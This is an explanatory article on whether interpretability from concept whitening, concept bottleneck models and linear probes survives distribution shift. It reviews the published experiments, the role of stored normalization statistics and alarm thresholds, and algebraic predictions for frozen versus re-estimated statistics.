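# Does interpretability built into training survive distribution shift?

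## Interpretable layers, stored statistics and kinds of distribution shift

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Some training procedures tie chosen internal quantities to named human concepts, such as "airplane" or "bone spur". Other networks are trained without this constraint, and researchers fit small classifiers to their internals afterwards. Either way, the interpretation depends on quantities estimated from training data, and the inputs a network receives in use often differ from that data, which is called a distribution shift.

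In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) took an 18-layer network that classifies photographs of places and reserved one dimension of one layer for "airplane". When they used the second layer, the photographs with the highest airplane scores generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". At the sixteenth layer, the top photographs all matched the concept. The second-layer score is therefore a fair guide to airplanes only as long as most pale objects against blue are airplanes. If the network were given photographs of a harbour full of white boats, or photographs taken through a lens with a blue cast, it would still produce a score for each one, but the score might no longer indicate an airplane. The sixteenth-layer result doesn't show whether that layer would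 remain reliable under such a shift, because its photographs came from the same collection as the training data.

### Activations, directions and concept scores

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) writes the i-th output as f(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), where h is the incoming list, f is the nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights w and the constants b. The outputs are called the layer's activations. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer slides small filters across the image, and the responses of one filter at all positions form a channel.

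A layer with d activations maps each input to a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a list of d numbers whose squares sum to one, and an input's score along the direction is the inner product of its activations with those numbers. For example, if a layer has two activations and an input produces (3, 4), its score along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Its score along (1, 0) is 3, the first activation. A direction like (1, 0), which picks out a single dimension, is called an axis.

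Concept whitening, the method behind the airplane example, uses a layer that whitens activations and then rotates them. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives activations zero mean, unit variance and no correlation between dimensions. The rotation makes each chosen axis, called a concept axis, respond to example images of one chosen concept.

A concept bottleneck model goes further and routes the whole prediction through the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)). In the paper's medical example, g turns a knee x-ray x into ten numbers for clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those numbers alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite its number and have f predict again, which is called a concept intervention.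 A known weakness of these models is leakage, in which label information that isn't part of the named concepts can reach f through the concept scores.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on the activations of a finished network to detect some property. Training the probe does not change the network. A probe used to raise an alarm when its output crosses a threshold is a monitor, though other classifiers can serve as monitors too.

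The argument for building concepts in is that nothing in ordinary training makes a network represent each concept in one place. Chen and colleagues note that if all activations lie far from the origin, the directions towards very different concepts will nearly coincide. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to standard networks and compared them with bottleneck models. On the graded x-ray findings, the probes had a root-mean-square error of 0.68, against 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models. On 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour, the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time and the bottleneck models 3.1% to 3.4%. This advantage was measured on held-out images from the collections used in training. It may not hold for images from elsewhere, because the concept layer's outputs are estimates learned from those collections.

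### What a network stores for test time

The plainest of these estimates sit in batch normalization layers. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, transforms each activation x in a channel as follows:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),  y = γx̂ + β

Here μ is the channel's mean, σ² its variance, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale γ and the offset β along with the weights. If a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, an activation of 6 becomes 1 because it is one standard deviation above the mean.

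During training, the layer computes μ and σ² for each small batch of examples, over all the images in the batch and all positions in them. At test time, the output for one image should not depend on which other images are processed with it, so Ioffe and Szegedy use stored averages of the means and variances from many training batches. With everything fixed, the layer multiplies its input by γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds a constant. Unlike γ and β, the stored μ and σ² are measurements of the training data, so they can go out of date.

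A network's statistics are frozen if it reuses the stored values unchanged, and re-estimated if the same quantities are computed again from unlabelled test data. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) re-estimate them for each test batch. They note that large systems usually process inputs in batches, so the necessary data is often available. Their method needs more than a single image.

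Concept whitening replaces a batch normalization layer and stores more statistics. Chen and colleagues keep the mean of every channel and a whitening matrix derived from the covariances between channels, both averaged over training batches. For a layer with 512 channels, batch normalization stores 1,024 statistics, while the whitening mean and matrix have 262,656 entries, not counting the rotation that aligns the axes with concepts. The meaning of a concept axis therefore depends on both the channels' averages and how the channels varied together in the training data.

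Language models mostly do without such stored statistics. Ba and colleagues proposed layer normalization (LayerNorm), which computes the mean and standard deviation across one layer's activations for a single input, so the computation is the same in training and at inference. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean. Their RMSNorm divides each activation by the root mean square of the layer's activations, √((a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n), and multiplies the result by a learned gain. The list (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the gain, and (6, 8) becomes exactly the same list. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes batch normalization as used mainly in convolutional networks, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm as the two main types in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *The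 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use RMSNorm.

A transformer of this sort stores no running mean or variance, so it cannot fail because those statistics no longer match its inputs. However, a probe on such a model still has weights and a threshold fitted to a particular dataset, and these are frozen just as stored statistics would be.

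### Kinds of shift

Data is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual three classes of distribution shift, which differ in which probabilities change. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs x changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. In concept shift, the relation p(y|x) itself changes. "Concept" here refers to the definition of the label and is unrelated to the concept axes and bottlenecks in the interpretability literature.

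For interpretable layers it is more useful to sort shifts by what happens in the world.

Low-level corruption, such as noise, blur or pixelization, changes an image's pixels but not its content. The test collection CIFAR-10-C applies 19 corruptions, at five strengths each, to a set of small photographs. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, define a low-level shift as one that leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged. In real models the scores can change under noise, which they list as a failure. The definition is best read as a standard for models to meet, since a blurred airplane is still an airplane and its score should not change.

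A changed background or correlation alters which concepts appear together. In the Waterbirds dataset, the example that Choi and colleagues use, a land background replaces the water behind a bird. The concept "water" is no longer in the picture, so some concept scores should change, but the bird and its label should not. A model that learned to recognise waterbirds by the water will now make mistakes.

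Prevalence shift is a change in how often a class or concept occurs, while its appearance stays the same. For classes, it is also called label shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease where infected people present the same features in the training and test populations, but one population may have many more of them. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, list season, geography and biased sample selection among the common causes.

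A new domain changes many things at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the shift arises from ordinary use. One has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and models are trained on some cameras and tested on others. Another splits tissue slides from five hospitals in the same way. Light, background and the mix of species differ between cameras, so a single test set can combine a corruption, a changed background and a prevalence shift. The benchmark was created partly because artificial shifts are an unreliable guide to shifts like these. Models that withstand corrupted images can still fail on images from a different dataset.

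In the remaining kind of shift, the inputs stay the same and the model changes. If a developer trains a network further after someone has fitted a probe to it, the same inputs then produce different activations, so the probe receives a distribution it wasn't fitted to. Ioffe and Szegedy describe the same mechanism within training. They write a network as F₂(F₁(u, Θ₁), Θ₂), where u is the input and Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the parameters of its early and late parts. Whenever Θ₁ changes, the inputs to F₂ change too, even for identical u. If a frozen probe takes the place of F₂, its inputs change in the same way when the model is updated.

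### What may survive a shift

"Does an interpretable layer still work under distribution shift?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ for the same model on the same test set.

- Task accuracy: the network still predicts the right label.
- Ranking: inputs that contain the concept still score above inputs that do not.
- Scale: a given score or threshold still means what it meant on the training data.
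- Use: when a person corrects a concept, the prediction changes as intended.

Papers most often report task accuracy, and how much it reveals about concepts depends on the design. In a concept bottleneck model, every prediction passes through the concept scores, so accuracy will usually drop if those scores collapse. In a concept whitening layer, perhaps only three of several hundred axes are assigned to concepts. Later layers can use all the others, so accuracy can hold up even when the axis labeled "airplane" has come to track something else. The link between accuracy and concepts is weaker still with a probe, because the network's predictions do not pass through it.

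Use applies only where a prediction depends on the concept score, so it doesn't apply to a probe, because overwriting a probe's output changes nothing in the network. For bottleneck models, Koh and colleagues say that the validity of interventions depends on concept accuracy, the share of concepts that the model predicts correctly on held-out data. They caution that a model that relies on accidental correlations in the training data can still show high concept accuracy if the held-out data has the same correlations.

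The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, if three photographs with an airplane score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on the airplane axis, and four without one score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one airplane photograph and one other. The airplane photograph scores higher in eleven of them, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

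If an alarm sounds for every score above 0.5, one of the four photographs without an airplane sets it off, a false positive rate of 25%, and one of the three with an airplane does not, a false negative rate of 33%. If a new camera then halves every score, the photographs stay in the same order, so all twelve comparisons come out as before and AUROC is still 0.92. But the highest score is now 0.45, so the alarm never sounds. The false positive rate drops to zero and the false negative rate rises to 100%. Mixing photographs from both cameras would also make the ranking worse. Pooling all fourteen, with ties counted as half, lowers AUROC to 0.86.

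A change in prevalence can alter the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct, even when its error rates and AUROC stay the same. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. Among 1,000 photographs of which 500 show airplanes, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 show airplanes, it raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The share of correct alarms falls from 89% to about 7%, so an operator would want a different threshold. In experiments on 24 two-class medical imaging tasks, Godau and colleagues found that decision thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over once the class proportions changed, while AUROC remained a dependable measure.

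In hospitals too, a model's scores can still rank cases well when their scale has shifted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 screening sites in London, with an alarm threshold based on images from 2016. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in their earlier retrospective study. But the system flagged 11.3% of cases at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Screening found cancer in only 0.79% of all cases in the trial, so most of those flags had to be false alarms. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The cause is less clear, because the women screened varied a good deal from week to week and the human readers' results shifted too. Equipment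 may be one cause, since in the retrospective data, images from a newer scanner model led to recalls in 10.9% of cases, against 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer.

Distribution shift can also make a warning system raise too few alarms. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital warning system with a configured threshold of 0.72, which almost no reading from a new group of patients reached. F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of events caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.078. Ranking and calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) were intact. Only the threshold had failed, because a suitable threshold depends on both the distribution of scores and the frequency of the event, and both had changed.

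## Concept whitening and what its published tests measured

In both hospital examples the problem centred on one number, the alarm threshold, but a score on a concept axis depends on all the means and covariances that its layer stores and on the rotation that aligns the axis with its concept. These all come from training data, which Chen and colleagues took from two collections of photographs in their main experiment.

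### Why ordinary activations make poor concept directions

Before concept whitening, researchers usually looked for concepts in already trained networks. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for example, fits a linear probe to images with and without a concept and takes the probe's direction as the concept's direction. Chen and colleagues argue that the geometry of an ordinary layer can make such directions misleading.

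Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (10, 11) for airplanes and (11, 10) for beds. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two directions, is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For these two averages, which lie far from the origin, it is 0.995. Subtracting the overall mean, (10.5, 10.5), leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in opposite directions.

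Centring does not always solve the problem. Batch normalization gives each activation mean zero and variance one, but two activations can still rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.8, the data forms a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. Two concepts with averages (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, largely because both lie towards the same end of the ellipse, and they may have nothing else in common.

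### From whitening to named axes

For a list of activations z, the whitening step computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here μ is the mean of the activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and W is the whitening matrix. Many matrices satisfy the condition, and Chen and colleagues use W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the principal directions of the data and Λ holds the variance along each of them. Multiplying by W rotates the data so that its principal directions lie along the coordinate axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back.

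In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). W has 1.49 on its diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. It maps (2, 1) to (2.24, 0) and (1, 2) to (0, 2.24), so the cosine similarity of the two concepts falls from 0.8 to 0.

Those two concepts land exactly on the coordinate axes only because the numbers are convenient. Usually a concept's images end up in some arbitrary direction after whitening. However, whitened data stays white under any rotation. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, then QᵀW is also a whitening matrix, because (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to turn the axes towards the concepts. The j-th column of Q, written qⱼ, becomes the axis for concept j, and an input's score on it is

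sⱼ(z) = qⱼᵀW(z − μ)

Each concept has its own axis and a set of example images. Training chooses Q to maximize the images' average score on their concept's axis, summed over all concepts, while keeping the axes at right angles (QᵀQ = I).

The sum has no term that lowers the score of an image without the concept. Whitening and the right angles between axes separate the chosen concepts from each other, so an object that isn't one of them can score high on any of their axes. The sum also rises when an axis picks up anything else the example images share. If most airplane pictures contain blue sky, turning the axis towards blue sky raises the average.

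In a convolutional network, the layer applies this calculation at every position of the image, producing a map of scores for each axis. To get one score per image, Chen and colleagues keep the largest value in each small region of the map and average those values.

### Training on two datasets

Training alternates between the network's ordinary task and the alignment of the axes:

1. With Q fixed, draw a batch from the main dataset and adjust the weights below and above the layer to reduce classification error.
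2. Update the running averages of μ and W.
3. After every 20 batches, draw images of each concept and adjust Q to raise their scores, with everything else fixed.

An ordinary gradient step on Q would stretch the axes and tilt them away from right angles. Chen and colleagues therefore use a Cayley transform, which replaces Q with

(I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient and η is the step size. Because Aᵀ = −A, the factor in front of Q is always a rotation. For example, with two axes, η = 1, and off-diagonal entries of 0.2 and −0.2 in A, the step turns both axes by 11.4°. At test time, Q keeps its value from the end of training, as do the stored μ and W.

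In the main experiment the network classifies scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. The concept images come from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around 80 types of object. Chen and colleagues cut out the boxed objects and used the crops as examples. A concept score therefore depends on training data in four ways:

| Part of the calculation | Data behind it | How training sets it |
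|---|---|---|
| Weights of the layers below | Places365 scenes and labels | Gradient steps on classification error |
| Mean μ | Places365 scenes | Running average over batches |
| Whitening matrix W | Places365 scenes | Running average over batches |
| Rotation Q | MS COCO crops | Cayley step every 20 batches |

The crops look quite different from the scenes. An airplane fills its crop, whereas a photograph of an airfield may show one in the distance. The layer centres the crops with the mean of the scenes, so any general difference between crops and scenes, such as tight framing, can remain after centring and add to the scores. Chen and colleagues do not measure how much it adds.

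So even a newly trained layer scores images that do not match its μ and W, and its axes still rank held-out crops well (see the purity results below). That is weak evidence of robustness, because training fitted Q with the mismatch already present and could compensate for it. Q is fixed after training, so it cannot adjust to later changes in the inputs.

### Accuracy, similarity and purity

Chen and colleagues took networks already trained on Places365, replaced one batch normalization layer in each with concept whitening, and trained them for one more pass through the data. They report that top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's top-ranked class is correct, went from 53.6% to 53.3% for VGG16, from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet18, from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet50 and from 55.3% to 55.5% for DenseNet161. These are averages over five runs with three random concepts each,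 and over different positions of the layer. With nine concepts instead of three, ResNet18's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

The layer therefore costs little accuracy on familiar scenes, though task accuracy says almost nothing about the few named axes.

A more direct test measured the cosine similarity between images of seven concepts at the sixteenth layer of ResNet18. The average similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening. The ratio of that similarity to the similarity between images of the same concept fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Chen and colleagues also trained a standard network with an extra penalty for misclassifying the concepts. Its similarity between different concepts stayed around 0.74 and its ratio was 0.85, so training a network to distinguish concepts did not by itself put their representations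 at right angles.

The two figures for concept whitening also imply that images of the same concept are not very similar. Dividing the similarity between different concepts (0.05) by the ratio (0.35) gives a similarity within a concept of roughly 0.14, compared with nearly 0.8 in the standard network. Two pictures of airplanes share a component along the airplane axis but differ in most other directions.

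Chen and colleagues measure the "purity" of an axis by how well it separates held-out crops of its concept from crops of the other 79 objects, scored by AUROC. At the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, AUROC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". At the second layer, it was 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692, respectively. Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the axes were generally purer than the directions found by TCAV or a related method and the best single filter of a standard network.

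The comparison with TCAV was uneven because the negative examples used to train the TCAV directions differed from those in the test. The training negatives were random images of whole scenes from the main dataset, while the test negatives were crops. A classifier trained to separate airplane crops from scenes can succeed partly by recognising crops, which does not help when every test image is a crop. Some of concept whitening's lead over TCAV may therefore come from this distribution shift.

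In a separate study of skin lesions, Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of 9,058 images from one archive and tested on the rest. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without. The concepts were a patient age under 20 and a lesion size of at least 10 mm. The age axis was purer than the directions from other methods, but all methods were about equal for size.

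They also shuffled the scores on each axis between images and measured how much the classification error grew. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than most, but the axis that mattered most, the 76th, had no concept assigned to it. The image regions that activated it tended to lie along the borders of lesions, which doctors use to recognise melanoma. A distribution shift that made the 76th axis unreliable could therefore lower this model's accuracy without changing the age or size scores, while the same damage to the age axis would barely affect accuracy.

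### Axes that respond to a stand-in

The second-layer "airplane" axis has an AUROC of 0.818, well above chance, even though it seems to respond mainly to colour. Its top photographs show pale objects on blue. If 70% of airplane crops and 6% of other crops had that look, an axis that gave a high score to every image with it and a low score to every other image would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.70 − 0.06)/2 = 0.82.

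The harbour full of white boats could have an airport beside it, where many airplanes stand on grey tarmac. If 20% of the airplanes and 40% of the other objects are pale against a blue background, AUROC becomes 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.40)/2 = 0.40, which is worse than guessing. This would happen even if μ and W still fitted the data perfectly, because the axis would respond exactly as before.

AUROC on familiar data doesn't show which feature an axis uses as a stand-in for its concept. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the map of scores to one number, and the second-layer axes changed with the method. The top images for "person" showed dense texture when they averaged the whole map, but vertical lights against a dark background when they averaged the regional maxima. The AUROCs were fairly close, at 0.714 and 0.757, yet the axes might fail under different shifts, the first when texture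 changes and the second when lighting does.

Deeper layers reduce this problem but do not remove it. Chen and colleagues tracked how a photograph of a sunset ranked for different concepts across the network's layers. At the second layer, its warm colours gave it a high rank for "bed" and a low rank for "airplane", but its "airplane" rank rose in later layers. They suggest that the network may use sky to detect airplanes. If so, a sixteenth-layer axis with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out crops may still depend partly on the sky.

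Barton, Le and colleagues, in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, found a similar case with birds. They placed the concept whitening layer at each of eight positions in ResNet18. At the first two positions, the background often influenced the concept axes. By the seventh, most axes picked out the right part of the bird, but several of the top images for the "green nape" axis showed green leaves behind a bird whose nape was not green. They attributed this to annotation errors. Whatever the cause, the axis would be unreliable for identifying green napes in new photographs taken in a forest.

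On other datasets, an axis can fail even on familiar test images. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the original method to pictures of fruit and weeds. At the fourth layer, the top five images for "Melrose apple" were all weeds. Similar mismatches persisted until the eighth layer.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing distribution shift when they fitted the axes to MS COCO crops and then looked at the Places365 photographs that scored highest on each axis. When the scenes didn't contain the object, the top photographs showed something similar, with tents for "umbrella" and slats and wood textures for "bench". This shows that the axes carry over to some extent from crops to full scenes. But some photographs always rank highest, even if none contains the object, so someone who saw only the scores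 could wrongly conclude that the collection contains umbrellas. Chen and colleagues judged these rankings by eye and calculated AUROCs only on crops.

### What the later variants tested

Researchers have since changed how the axes relate to each other and applied the method to other kinds of data. They have mostly tested whether the axes are purer or the predictions more accurate on the usual benchmarks.

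To keep related concepts close together, Dai and colleagues arranged 21 classes of agricultural objects in a tree, so that "Melrose" and "Fuji" are kinds of "apple". Their objective also rewards a parent class for scoring on the axes of its children, and a penalty keeps sibling classes closer to each other than to their cousins. Training updates Q after every 30 batches. With ResNet50, accuracy was 69.49%, against 69.25% for ordinary concept whitening, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. They split one collection of 9,173 images 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. Taking the concept images from the training set removes the mismatch between crops and scenes, but the test images come from the same collection, so the results don't measure performance under distribution shift.

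Barton and colleagues deal with the many unnamed axes by dividing the layer into groups, such as "beak" or "nape colour", and giving each group some labelled axes and at least one free one. In one experiment they included birds with blue napes in the nape group without labelling the colour, and the free axis identified them. On a set of 36 bird concepts, mean AUROC at the seventh position was 0.82, against 0.67 for ordinary concept whitening. With MS COCO objects, the advantage largely disappeared in deeper layers. They also report higher purity than a concept bottleneck model on both datasets, for example 0.82 against 0.77 on the larger set of bird concepts. All these figures come from standard benchmark images, with no shifted test set.

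*Explainable AI in drug discovery* (Proietti, Ragno and colleagues, 2023) extends concept whitening to graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The concepts are chemical properties, such as a molecular weight below 500. The best version raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.97 in predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. On a set of compounds tested against HIV, one way of computing the concept scores lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.69. AUROC here measures how well the network predicts these outcomes, so the results can't show whether a concept axis keeps its meaning on unfamiliar molecules.

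Proietti and colleagues also tied some concepts to the data, using each dataset's average as the cutoff where chemists had no established one. A molecule counts as an example of high "drug-likeness", a score from 0 to 1, if it scores above 0.62 in the blood–brain barrier dataset, but only above 0.52 in a dataset about an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. A molecule that scores 0.58 is therefore a positive example in the enzyme model but not in the blood–brain barrier model, although both axes have the same name. A chemist who applied such an axis to a new dataset would still be using the old dataset's cutoff for "high".

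Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, used concept whitening to model other agents. Their network observes a person playing a search and rescue game in Minecraft and predicts which room or victim the player will go to next. Ten concepts cover the time on the mission clock, what the player was told beforehand, and what is in view. Accuracy rose from 73.0% without concept whitening to 84.0% with it. Without the concepts for what the player had been told, accuracy fell to 69.2%, and with only the three concepts for what was in view, it fell to 41.2%. Chen and colleagues' finding that the layer barely reduces accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every task and choice of concepts.

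The test data was a held-out fifth of 75 recorded games, all from the same study. Oguntola and colleagues could also identify the type of target the network had predicted from the concept scores alone, with 92% to 93% accuracy. This shows that the scores are closely linked to the network's predictions, but not that a high score for "critical victim in view" means one was in view, and a new building or new rules could change whether it does.

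### Has anyone tested the axes under shift?

Two searches in December 2026, one of preprints and one of the wider web, found no studies that measure concept-whitened axes on shifted inputs, but two searches are too few to rule one out. They also did not cover the experiments in concept-attention whitening (a 2024 variant for diagnosing skin lesions, cited by Barton and colleagues) or any later applications in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

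*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) cites concept whitening in support of the idea that models grounded in medical concepts should rely less on accidental correlations and generalise better. This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues' experiments don't test it, and Corbetta and colleagues didn't include concept whitening in their own experiments.

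A different method finds concept directions in a network and penalises activations that stray from them during training. Networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease from one set of retinal photographs and were then tested on five unseen sets. An ordinary network's balanced accuracy fell from 96.8% on the original data to an average of 57.2% on the new sets, where guessing would give 50%. The concept penalty raised that average to 58.3%. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds a concept layer to a trained network and lets some information bypass it, reached 59.8%, and the two methods together reached 61.2%. Concepts helped a little, but all of these models lost most of their advantage over guessing.

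Even this experiment doesn't show what happened to the concepts, because the results on the five new sets cover only the diagnosis. In a closer test, reported in an appendix, Corbetta and colleagues made test images by pasting patches of diseased tissue into healthy retinas. They compared a network trained on the source of those patches with one trained on other retinal photographs. Concept classifiers separated the images about equally well in both. But the team fitted the classifiers separately for each network, so the comparison shows that both networks contained usable information about the concept. It doesn't test whether a direction fitted once keeps working on new images.

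Testing whether concept whitening's interpretability survives distribution shift would, as a first step, require little new data. Researchers could keep μ, W and Q fixed in Chen and colleagues' trained network, blur the held-out MS COCO crops or paste the objects onto new backgrounds, and recompute the AUROC of each axis. Blurring would test whether the AUROC holds up when image quality drops, and new backgrounds would test how much the "airplane" axis depends on the sky.

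## What the algebra predicts when the statistics no longer fit

We can predict part of the outcome of such a test from the layer's formula. Given the activations z from the layers below, a concept whitening layer only subtracts a mean and multiplies by two matrices, so if we know how the mean and covariance of z change, we can calculate the new mean and covariance of the scores. The results below are derivations with invented numbers, not measurements of a trained network.

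When the data shifts, an operator can keep the frozen μ and W or re-estimate both from the new data. The rotation Q stays fixed either way, because refitting it would require new example images of each concept.

### Frozen statistics

Suppose the shifted activations have mean μ′ and covariance Σ′. The layer still computes s = QᵀW(z − μ), so over the shifted data the scores have

mean QᵀW(μ′ − μ) and covariance QᵀWΣ′WᵀQ

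If the mean and covariance of the activations have not changed, the scores have a mean of zero, and their covariance is the identity matrix because WΣWᵀ = I. If the mean of the activations changes, the average scores move with it. If their covariance changes, the axes generally become correlated again.

For example, take a layer with two activations whose whitened axes already line up with the concepts, so that Q = I, and let

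Σ = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], which gives W = [[0.75, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.75]]

If a new camera adds 2 to the first activation of every image, the scores change by W(2, 0) = (1.5, −0.5). Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and an alarm sounds whenever the score on axis 1 exceeds 2. The alarm now sounds for 30.9% of images, up from 2.3%. An alarm with the same threshold on axis 2 would now sound for 0.6% of images instead of 2.3%, although the second activation hasn't changed. Batch normalization would have moved only the first score, by 2/√2.5 = 1.26. Whitening spreads the shift across scores because each whitened score combines several activations.

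The effect of a shift also depends on its direction, because W divides by the standard deviation of the training data in each direction. In this example the training data has variance 4 along (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1), so a shift of length 2 moves the scores by a distance of 1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. A whitened layer is therefore most sensitive to shifts in the directions where its training data varied least. If the standard deviation in some direction was 0.01, a shift of 0.05 in that direction moves the scores by 5.

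If the means stay the same but the correlation flips sign, Σ′ becomes [[2.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 2.5]]. The frozen scores then have covariance [[2.125, −1.875], [−1.875, 2.125]], a correlation of −0.88. Their variance has more than doubled, so the alarm on axis 1 goes off for 8.5% of images even though the average score is still zero.

These figures describe the whole collection of images. With frozen statistics, an image whose activations have not changed gets the same score as before, whatever other images come with it.

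### Re-estimated statistics

If the operator computes the mean and covariance afresh, the scores become

s′ = QᵀW′(z − μ′), where W′ᵀW′ = Σ′⁻¹

By construction, the new scores average zero, have unit variance and are uncorrelated. However, the score on axis j was the inner product of the centred activations with Wᵀqⱼ, and it is now their inner product with W′ᵀqⱼ. This vector is the axis's reading direction, and it turns whenever the change in W alters more than the vector's length.

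In the example with the flipped correlation, W′ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]. The reading direction of axis 1 turns about 37 degrees, from (0.75, −0.25) to (0.75, 0.25). An image whose activations lie (2, 2) from the mean used to score 1 and now scores 2. One at (2, −2) used to score 2 and now scores 1, so the two images swap places in the ranking.

Whether the turn does harm depends on why the correlation flipped. If the new collection contains a different mix of images, each with the same activations as before, re-estimation has changed a working axis for no reason. If instead a new camera reverses the sign of the second activation, measured from its mean, an image that used to lie at (2, 2) now lies at (2, −2). The re-estimated axis 1 gives it a score of 1, the same as before the shift, while the frozen axis gives it 2. Both causes produce the same μ′ and Σ′, so those statistics can't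 distinguish them. Even with the new camera, re-estimation restores only the scores on axis 1, because those on axis 2 have their signs reversed.

There is a general reason for this. Suppose a shift changes every input's activations from z to Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix. Then W′A also whitens the original data, and any two whitening matrices for the same data differ only by an orthogonal matrix. So W′A = RW for some orthogonal R, and the re-estimated scores are

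s′ = QᵀRW(z − μ)

Re-estimation removes the offset b, but R remains between the old whitened activations and the rotation Q. Training fitted Q without R, so re-estimation fully restores the scores only if R = I.

In *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) treat batch normalization as whitening that ignores correlations. If a shift only adds an offset to each channel and rescales it by a positive factor, re-estimating the batch normalization statistics removes the shift exactly, as Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) note in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. Full whitening of the kind Chen and colleagues use lacks this guarantee. In the two-activation example, when the first activation doubles, re-estimation leaves an R that rotates the whitened scores by 6.3 degrees.

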